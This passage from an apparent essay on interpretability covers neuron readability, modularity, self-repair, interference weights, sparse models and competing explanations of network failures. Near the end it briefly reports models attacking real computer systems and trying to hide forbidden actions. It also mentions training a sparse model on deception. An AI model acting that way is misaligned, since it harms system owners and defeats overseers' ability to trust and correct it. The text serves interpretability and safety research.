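A sparse autoencoder's preference for few features can mislead. In the example with five directions, the features at 0 and 144 degrees together produce the same activations as a weak feature at 72 degrees. When the input contains the first two, the autoencoder would tend to select the feature at 72 degrees instead, because that takes one feature rather than two. An engineer who trusted the result would conclude that the input contained the feature at 72 degrees and would look for the fault somewhere else.

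### The 2026 case for reading neurons directly

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that earlier studies had compared neurons unfairly with autoencoder features. Those studies had represented the neurons by the output of an MLP layer (the part of a language model that contains most of its neurons), where another set of weights has already mixed the neurons' activations together. When Arora and colleagues used the activations from before this mixing, the circuits for subject-verb agreement became about 100 times smaller.

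They suspect that this is because a network applies its fixed function to each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' own axes a special role that no set of axes has after the mixing. They closed the remaining gap by switching to a better way of estimating each neuron's effect. With this change, circuits of neurons reproduced the model's choice between "is" and "are" about as well as equally small circuits of autoencoder features, and without the approximation error.

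They next studied a two-step question: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for this question. The researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, written by another AI system, and sorted them into six groups with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4.

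For five of the six groups, the model's top answer changed, and in a way that fitted the group's name. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of a set of 50 similar questions.

These results count against Saba's claim that a hidden unit cannot stand for anything recognisable. But the circuit looks tidier than it is, because the selection leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some labels are also imprecise. For example, one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The researchers also chose the multiplying factor separately for each group, which gave every group a better chance of showing an effect.

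A much more sweeping claim followed in October, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

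In another example from the same network, a feature for cars spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and a colleague had thought this stored the car feature where later neurons could retrieve it, but the essay now reports that no later neuron does.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with newer architectural techniques that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% of those in the last layer of the retrained version.

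The more telling experiment varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will make unrelated things share them. In Cammarata's small networks, neurons instead covered broader categories, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for many specific kinds. This is good evidence against superposition in that classifier, but weaker evidence about language models, which must handle far more than the 1,000 image categories InceptionV1 distinguishes and so may run short of neurons in a different way.

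For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron that responded to ships when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two poles with one job each. Counting poles makes a network look simpler than counting neurons would, but this seems fair because an engineer can see the activation's sign and knows which job applies.

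Deciding what counts as one job is harder. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched it grow would count one job with offshoots, but someone who saw only the final list of texts might count two. Weak activations make jobs even harder to count. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on these choices and calls it a rough guide rather than a precise measurement.

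### Testing descriptions of neurons

Goodfire published more systematic tests in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They looked for three ways in which neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could be unreadable.

Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its activations. The model predicted text almost as well with only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts.

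Tigges and colleagues also tested whether neurons have too many roles to list. They traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases that work alike into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Finally, a short description can be good enough to predict what a neuron does. The researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in ordinary language, then gave the descriptions to another model. That model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

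The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most random text is unrelated to what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the model is wrong about 5% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones. It would correctly pick out 95 active passages, but it would also pick out 495 inactive ones, so only about one in six of its positive predictions would be right.

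A harder test replaced a neuron's real activations with ones that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description. On text where the neuron is strongly active, this undid 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement would. Descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. This matters little for explaining a model's usual behaviour, but it could matter more for a failure caused by many weak activations that happen to add up.

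inneratom-ai raised another doubt about the mixture-of-experts design. A neuron might look selective only because the model has already sorted the tokens before sending them to experts. In two other models of this type, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which suggests that much of the apparent cleanness came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

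### What a neuron adds, and where facts are

Most descriptions of neurons focus on what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute once active. A neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers read. However many things activate the neuron, it can move the total only along one line, in either direction.

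One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" to the output for two unrelated facts. One is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's contribution is simple, although it would look polysemantic to anyone who examined only its inputs. The existing automated description covers when the neuron is active and does not mention John.

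In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. An engineer would therefore not have to relearn what the outputs mean at every layer.

Their result on facts bears most directly on the premise about distributed representation. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so facts are distributed. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. The result therefore supports the premise's claim that each thing involves many neurons, but not its inference that reading neurons one by one does not reveal what the network is doing.

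Older networks can be different. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. Explanations that used neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, whose unreadable layers Cammarata blames on poor architecture, so the findings may not conflict. Still, an engineer can't assume that a given network's neurons are readable.

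### The critics' replies

Cammarata's essay attracted a lot of praise, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, but *Media Monitor* also reports objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no reason to change the big picture much.

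Potts defends interpretability research as a whole in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, arguing that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques eventually. His word "hunch" was reasonable for the October essay's claims about language models, which rested on preliminary audits. It fits the November papers less well, because they tested descriptions against what neurons actually did. A high score for describing neurons doesn't answer his other complaint, that the underlying problems are no easier.

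Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Someone might have a correct phrase for nearly every neuron in a model and still have no idea how those neurons together produce a proof or a lie. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the share of a model's workings that people understand, so the 0.01% is best read as "almost nothing". Cammarata partly agrees. *Media Monitor* does not quote him as claiming to have solved the problem, and reports that he considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

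### From readable neurons to a diagnosis

The neurons that people can interpret are not necessarily the important ones. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018), Morcos and Barrett of DeepMind deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured how much performance fell. Neurons with an obvious meaning, such as those that responded only to cats, were no more important than neurons that were hard to interpret. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's stronger activations are both more important and easier to describe, but this is consistent with the deletion result because they compared different activations rather than different neurons. The deletion result is still a good reason not to begin an investigation with whichever neurons have the clearest descriptions.

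Descriptions of neurons also leave out how the neurons affect each other. Arora and colleagues looked for the connections behind the choice of verb, starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons. They needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce a little over 80% of the model's preference, which is a lot for a simple piece of grammar. A diagnosis may not need most of these connections, or every neuron, but someone or something has to find the ones it does need. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways of grouping them.

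Suppose a model wrongly names John as the author of some other book. An engineer who knows what the "John" neuron adds can immediately check whether it contributed to the mistake. They can also foresee that switching it off might damage the answers about the Gospel and the password cracker, and predicting such side effects is a large part of diagnosis. But the mistake may remain after the neuron is removed, because altering a fact usually takes changes to many neurons. The engineer would then have a good lead and a list of things to test, but would still be well short of a diagnosis.

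An engineer who knows the five feature directions in the five-feature network can explain the failure with one line of arithmetic and predict exactly which other pairs will fail. So superposition makes diagnosis hard mainly when the directions are unknown. Repair would still be difficult once they are known, because moving one direction away from a neighbour moves it towards another.

Rare inputs are a more persistent problem. Researchers write and test their descriptions of neurons on large collections of ordinary text, but many serious failures happen on unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, notes that the original purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including outside the training data. A neuron can have a second role that rarely appears in ordinary text. Tigges and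 colleagues found a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado but, in rare cases, to tornadoes. If that neuron contributed to a mistake about tornadoes, an engineer who knew only its main description would probably dismiss it as irrelevant.

Investigators may not always have to work at the level of neurons. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into readable components. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's main reason is urgency, because models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the causes need to be found. The shift means that a team with years of experience in taking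 networks apart expects to make progress on the causes of particular failures before it has a full account of the parts. The shift does not show that the older programme would have failed. In many of its investigations, the team tries to find which part of the context drove a model's decision, and experimenters can test an answer by changing the context.

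## The lack of separate modules

The fault in a broken machine usually lies in one part, so an engineer can work on that part and ignore the rest. This works if the machine consists of modules, groups of components that interact strongly within the group and weakly with other groups. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, called such systems "nearly decomposable" in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962).

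Simon's example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If all the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon reach nearly the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes can ignore the other rooms. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

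Repair depends on this weak interaction. An engineer can test a module alone and trust the result because the rest of the system has little effect on it. They can also replace the module without side effects, since it has little effect on the rest of the system, as long as the new part provides what the other modules need. Bloch's one-line fix to binary search met this condition, so no other code had to change. Modules also narrow the search for joint effects. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs, but if they are divided into ten modules of 100, only 49,500 of those pairs lie within a module.

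Without separate modules, an engineer can't trust a test of one part or predict what replacing it will do. Modules don't guarantee a diagnosis, though. A microprocessor has them, and standard methods from neuroscience still failed to explain one.

### Blocks in the architecture

The named parts of a deep network, such as layers, attention heads and experts, are architectural blocks that a designer laid out before training. A functional module is a set of components that does one job and little else, and training does not necessarily put each job in its own block.

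Even very simple jobs are split across blocks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that OpenAI researchers trained on Python code. One of them closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using two neurons in its first MLP layer and part of an attention head several layers later. Replacing either block would disrupt this job and everything else the block does.

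The experts in a mixture-of-experts model look more like modules, because most of them are idle on any given token. But the model routes each token separately at each layer, so a single sentence passes through many experts. Switching off an expert that handles a certain kind of word would affect every behaviour that involves those words.

### Measuring modularity

Functional modules might still exist without matching the blocks. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, looked for them in image classifiers by treating each network as a graph. The neurons are points, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the size of the weight that connects them, ignoring its sign. A clustering program then divides the neurons into k groups, X₁ to X_k, and tries to minimize a score called the normalized cut, or n-cut:

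n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i), summed over all k groups.

W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i. The volume, vol(X_i), adds up the strengths of all links at every neuron in the group, so links inside the group count twice, once at each end.

Suppose a network has two groups, with links of total strength 9 inside each group and 2 between them. Each group has a volume of 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.1, so on average 10% of a group's link strength leads outside it.

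A low score may not mean much, since a few large weights can make any network look clustered. Filan therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks too. The table gives the share of link strength that leaves a group, calculated from Filan's n-cuts for networks that recognise handwritten digits. These networks have four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and Filan had pruned them until 90% of their weights were zero. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step.

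| Groups | Trained without dropout | Same, shuffled | Trained with dropout | Same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.1% | 46.0% | 51.0% |
| 7 | 65.1% | 67.3% | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 74.0% | 66.9% | 74.2% |

With four or more groups, the trained networks are more modular than the shuffled ones. The difference is small but too consistent to be luck. With ten groups, about two thirds or more of a group's link strength leads outside it, so the groups are much less separate than the parts of Simon's building. With two groups, the share is much lower, but it is just as low in the shuffled networks, probably because any layered network is easy to cut between two layers.

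Larger classifiers trained on ImageNet were also more modular than their shuffled versions, while several smaller convolutional networks were not. Learning seems to produce this added modularity. When Filan trained networks on random images with random labels, those that failed to learn the labels were no more modular than their shuffled versions. On a smaller set of random images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and each was more modular than all of its shuffled versions.

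Groups in the graph are useful to an engineer only if they do separate jobs. Filan tested this by removing the part of each group that lay in a single layer, one at a time, and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random groups of the same size. An unusual number of the groups were important, though in several networks the typical group mattered less than a random one. Removing a group did not reduce accuracy on some image classes much more than on others, so the clustering had not found, for example, a group for recognising cats. The groups may specialise in something less obvious.

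The method could miss modules, because it ignores how often neurons are active together. Two groups with strong links between them may rarely affect each other if they are active on different inputs. Still, *Explanation Beyond Intuition* was nearly right that dense networks have no natural boundaries, since the ones they have are faint.

### Components that compensate for each other

Ablation can badly understate how much a component of a language model contributes. Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the score of an answer. When an experimenter switches it off, a second head that had been inactive adds 1.7. The score drops by only 0.3, so the experimenter concludes that the first head hardly matters, even though it had contributed the full 2.0.

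Researchers call this self-repair. It can also make a fix fail. If the engineer wanted to remove the answer, switching off the head responsible would leave 85% of the support for it in place. One fault can hide another in a similar way.

The best-known real case is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model scores "Mary" 2.57 logits higher than "John" (logits are the raw scores that it converts into probabilities). Three attention heads help to produce the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28 logits, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

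In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer can make another compensate, which they named the Hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured this compensation, or self-repair, for single heads in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of text. They found that many heads in later layers undergo self-repair, but imperfectly, so removing a head usually still has a small, noticeable effect.

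Compensation can also occur when no head is deleted. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes it in a model that kept all its heads active but stored the weights of some at low precision. In another experiment, which removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, other components changed their contributions by a total of 0.51 logits, about half of the 0.97 logits of repair.

Researchers disagree about what the compensating components are doing. They may be backups, which stay idle until something else fails. Or they may be counterweights, which constantly oppose another component and stop when it disappears. Both can produce the same drop:

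| | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| First component, before removal | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Second component, before removal | 0 | −1.7 |
| Total before removal | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Second component, after the first is gone | +1.7 | 0 |
| Total after removal | 1.7 | 0 |
| Drop | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Removing only the second component would show whether it is a backup or a counterweight. The total would stay at 2.0 if it is a backup and rise from 0.3 to 2.0 if it is a counterweight.

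In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for counterweights. They studied how four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. They gradually shifted these neurons' activations from the value for a true statement to the value for its false counterpart, or the reverse, rather than only deleting the neurons. Gradual shifts can distinguish a counterweight, which should respond in proportion from the start, from a backup, which should do nothing until the signal has weakened enough to switch it on.

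Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and a straight line described the responses well. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the settings in between with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Fifty-two of the 68 opposed the main signal and the other 16 reinforced it. However, the researchers had picked components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere in the models.

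Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation seems too strong. They found seven counterweights among the heads of GPT-2 small. But *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already attributed 39% of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to two heads that suppress names, and found that the backup heads work differently. Counterweights and backup heads probably both exist.

A counterweight is always active, so an engineer can measure it before removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues could even estimate from the weights alone which components would respond most strongly. A perfectly idle backup is much harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that, in an intact model, it can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any method that scores components one by one.

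They measure each candidate's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. In the example with two heads, the backup's effect would grow from 0 to 1.7. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But because only eight of the 141 candidates were known backups, the top of the list still contained other heads. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, but the engineer has to know the main heads first. Self-repair therefore makes diagnosis slower and a single ablation unreliable, but the cause can still be found.

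### Readable features with misleading connections

Interference weights, which come from superposition, blur the boundaries between parts of a network even when the parts are understandable. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied them in very small artificial networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) then demonstrated them in a trained language model.

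Each component of the model reads from and writes to a shared running total. The strength of the connection between two components is the dot product of the direction one writes in and the direction the other reads from. Suppose token A writes in exactly the direction that raises token X's score, and the direction for token Y is 30 degrees away. Then A also raises Y's score, by cos 30° = 0.87 times as much, even if Y never follows A in any text.

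Training could prevent this if it could set each connection separately, but there are too many connections. The model that Turner and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a running total of 256 numbers. The direct path from the current token to the next one contains about 16.8 million connections (4,096 × 4,096), which are determined by about 2.1 million trained numbers (2 × 4,096 × 256). When training adjusts the useful connections, it inevitably changes others.

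Turner and colleagues replaced the neurons of this one-layer model with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million connections. They estimated each connection's effectiveness, or how much the model's predicted probabilities would change without it. For samples of connections, they also measured helpfulness, the average rise in the loss when they removed a connection. A connection is harmful if removing it lowers the loss on average.

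In one example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only do harm, but it has very little effect because other paths outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

Both ends of this connection are pieces of text and easy to understand, but an engineer who judged connections by size would still wrongly conclude that the model had learned to write "INutions". Size is not always misleading, since the strongest connections for a feature that detects Chinese text were also among the most helpful.

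Connections can also mislead because their effects combine. The largest positive direct inputs to a feature for line breaks came from information about a token's position in the text, but the model also passed information about position through its attention heads, and the two inputs nearly cancelled out. The direct inputs alone would wrongly suggest that the feature depended on position.

Turner and colleagues hoped that removing the interference would leave a small network that people could read. Deleting the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, in a model with a loss of 3.38. But almost half of the connections they sampled were helpful on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a model with one layer. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would still take about 8 million connections, nearly three times the original number of parameters.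 The researchers suspect that different features would give a sparser network, but nobody has found such features yet.

An engineer can avoid much of this by tracing a single failure, because only the connections active on that input matter. Olah and colleagues say this was the main reason for studying models one prompt at a time. But a trace of one prompt doesn't show how a repair would affect the model's behavior on other prompts. Effectiveness scores don't show this either, because they are averages over ordinary text and can miss a connection that matters only on unusual inputs.

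### Changing anything changes everything

Retraining a network spreads a change much further than editing it directly. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers add or remove an input, or change its distribution, training may alter the weights on all the others. Changing the training settings or the selection of data can have the same effect.

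Even a model with two weights behaves this way. Suppose a house's price depends equally on its floor area and its number of rooms, with a weight of 1 on each when both are in standard units, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The room counts are unreliable, so an engineer drops them and retrains the model. The weight on floor area rises to 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, because area now also accounts for part of the effect of rooms. An error in the area data now changes the predicted price by 1.8 times as much as before, even though the engineer didn't change that data.

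One remedy Sculley and colleagues discuss is to train separate models and combine their outputs. This helps if the problem divides naturally into parts. But combined models often work well because they make different mistakes, so improving one can make the whole system worse if its remaining mistakes then coincide with the others'.

Retraining may change every weight slightly without changing any behaviour that users would notice. Still, an engineer who retrains a network to fix a failure cannot assume that its other behaviours are the same as before, or that an earlier diagnosis still applies. By contrast, rewriting one function in a modular program leaves the source code of the others unchanged.

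### Networks with most weights set to zero

The main objection to the premise about modules is that it describes only the networks people have chosen to train. Gao and colleagues trained a different kind by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They began with an ordinary dense network and kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was not zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

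They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons or individual channels that carry a value) and 9 connections.

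Another circuit allowed Gao and colleagues to predict a failure. The circuit, found in one model, decides whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, so that the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers did not go on to repair the failure.

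A circuit can be small without being separate from the rest of the network. The four main components of the circuit for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Changing one of these components could therefore affect whatever the other 32 connections do. Gao and colleagues showed that each circuit is sufficient for its task and that deleting it ruins the model's performance on that task. These tests do not measure whether the model's other abilities survive the deletion, as they would have to if the circuit were a module that engineers could replace. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models.

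In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the main experiments and found evidence that pruning a model to find a small circuit can produce one that the original model does not use. Such a circuit might show a way of doing the task that differs from the model's. This is less of a concern for the bracket circuit, because it predicted failures of the complete model.

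Other follow-up work is more encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a small model on 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's confidence in the next word, while removing 11 random neurons made almost no difference. Like the Python results, these findings come from small models doing easy tasks.

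The main drawback of sparse models is that they need far more computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, the sparse equivalent of a $100 million training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Better software could reduce the gap, but the researchers expect that models of this kind will never approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

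### Learning or present training methods

How modular a network becomes depends partly on how it is trained. Gao and colleagues added one constraint to a standard training procedure and got much smaller circuits. Filan made small digit classifiers more modular by adding a penalty for links between groups of neurons. After pruning, the share of link strength that left a group fell from about 59% to 46%, though accuracy also fell, from 93.4% to 89.6%. Changing only the starting weights made plain layered networks more modular without reducing accuracy, but had much less effect on convolutional networks.

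Ordinary training does little to keep the parts of a network separate. It rewards accurate predictions, and a component that helps with ten tasks improves predictions more than a component that helps with one. Filan mentions that pressure to minimize connections may have made biological systems modular. The usual hardware for neural networks exerts no such pressure, because multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number.

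So the lack of modules results from present training methods, but developers can't simply drop these methods, because they also make strong models affordable. In Brooks's terms, the difficulty is accidental, but avoiding it costs so much that it looks essential. The premise that networks lack separate modules is true to a degree of today's strongest models: their parts have boundaries, but a lot crosses them. It would fail if someone found a way to keep parts separate at, say, twice the cost of dense training rather than 100 times.

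The strongest models may not need to be modular. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed a single channel that represented the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second attempt, on a different task, had a weaker effect. They suggest training a sparse model of this kind on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far less compute than training a sparse version of the whole model.

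## When several explanations fit the same failure

An engineer may find the part of a network that causes a failure, and be able to change it without affecting the rest, but still be wrong about what it does. Experiments usually correct such mistakes by ruling out the wrong explanations. The fourth premise is that experiments on deep networks often leave several explanations possible.

### Underdetermination and lack of data

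Evidence underdetermines an explanation when several incompatible explanations fit it equally well. This is different from having too little data, because more data of the same kind will not help us choose between the explanations.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence doesn't give one, so the translation is acceptable. But the model may have chosen the masculine because it associates doctors with men. Suppose an investigator finds a neuron that makes the model write the masculine "el", and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is active for all of these people, so it could be responding to doctors or to men.

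Suppose a model treats a doctor as a man, and one part of the model is active when it does. If that part responds to doctors, the model is choosing a gender by profession, which may be an undesirable bias. If that part responds to men, it only passes on a gender, and its activity is no evidence of bias, though an earlier part of the model may still have assumed that the doctor was a man.

A million more sentences of this kind would leave the question open. If 1% of the doctors were women, the investigator would only need more data. A sample of 100 sentences about doctors would include about one woman, and a sample of 10,000 would include about 100.

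Lee and colleagues also imagine the neuron being active for "The doctor is the man", but this sentence has both a doctor and a man in it and so fits both readings. A female doctor and a man with another job make better tests. Together they also separate two further possibilities:

| What the neuron responds to | "The doctor lost her stethoscope" | "The nurse lost his stethoscope" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Active | Inactive |
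| Men | Inactive | Active |
| Anyone who is either | Active | Active |
| Only male doctors | Inactive | Inactive |

Two short sentences can therefore distinguish between explanations that a million others could not, provided the investigator thinks of those explanations. Automatic methods don't avoid this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, a method that learns only by reconstructing activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions.

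### Counting the explanations that pass

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues applied this idea to explanations of networks. They fixed the criteria an explanation must meet, then counted how many incompatible explanations met them. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

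There are several ways to compute even a function as simple as the exclusive or of two inputs, A and B. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check whether A is true and B false, or B true and A false. Both methods give the right answer in all four cases, but their intermediate steps differ, so an engineer would expect to find different things inside the network depending on which method it used.

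Méloux and colleagues tested the two main strategies for explaining a network:

- One strategy starts by looking for a circuit that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. The researchers found 85 perfect circuits. They then looked for logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with each neuron's activations. The average circuit had about 536 such interpretations, which makes 45,543 in total.
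- The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. To test a match, the researchers copied activations from one input into the network's run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and they found 159 ways of matching them to the network's neurons.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so these numbers can't be due to a shortage of test cases. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

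These counts make the problem look worse than it is for an engineer. Two explanations count as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. And the test for circuits shows that a circuit can perform the task alone, not that the whole network relies on it. A diagnosis has to predict what happens when someone changes the whole network, and testing such predictions would eliminate some candidates. Sixteen tests would reduce 45,543 explanations to one if each eliminated half of the remaining candidates, but few tests would divide them so evenly, and in a large network nobody can list the candidates.

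Researchers have found rival circuits in language models too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the task with Mary and John in GPT-2, using a search that penalised overlap with circuits it had already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each did the task perfectly when all other connections were set to zero. They shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can contain several mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after a failure.

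This conclusion should be treated with some caution. By their own figures, removing either circuit left more than 90% of the other in place, but accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. So a circuit that does the task in isolation may not be able to do it within the rest of the model. A search through some 32,000 connections may put together a circuit that can do the task rather than find one the model uses. Drori suspected the same of the circuits in sparse models.

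### A microprocessor with known modules

Clear modules may not leave less room for rival explanations. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used a virtually identical processor. Engineers know where the 6502's modules are and how each module's output depends on its input.

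Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors. They forced each one in turn to stay on and checked whether the processor could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. With any one of 1,560 transistors forced on, none of the games started. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one.

Those 186 transistors help with simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need and the others did not. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors". The result also depends on which games Jonas and Kording chose. Each of the 200 transistors that stopped two games would have looked specific to one if they had left out the other.

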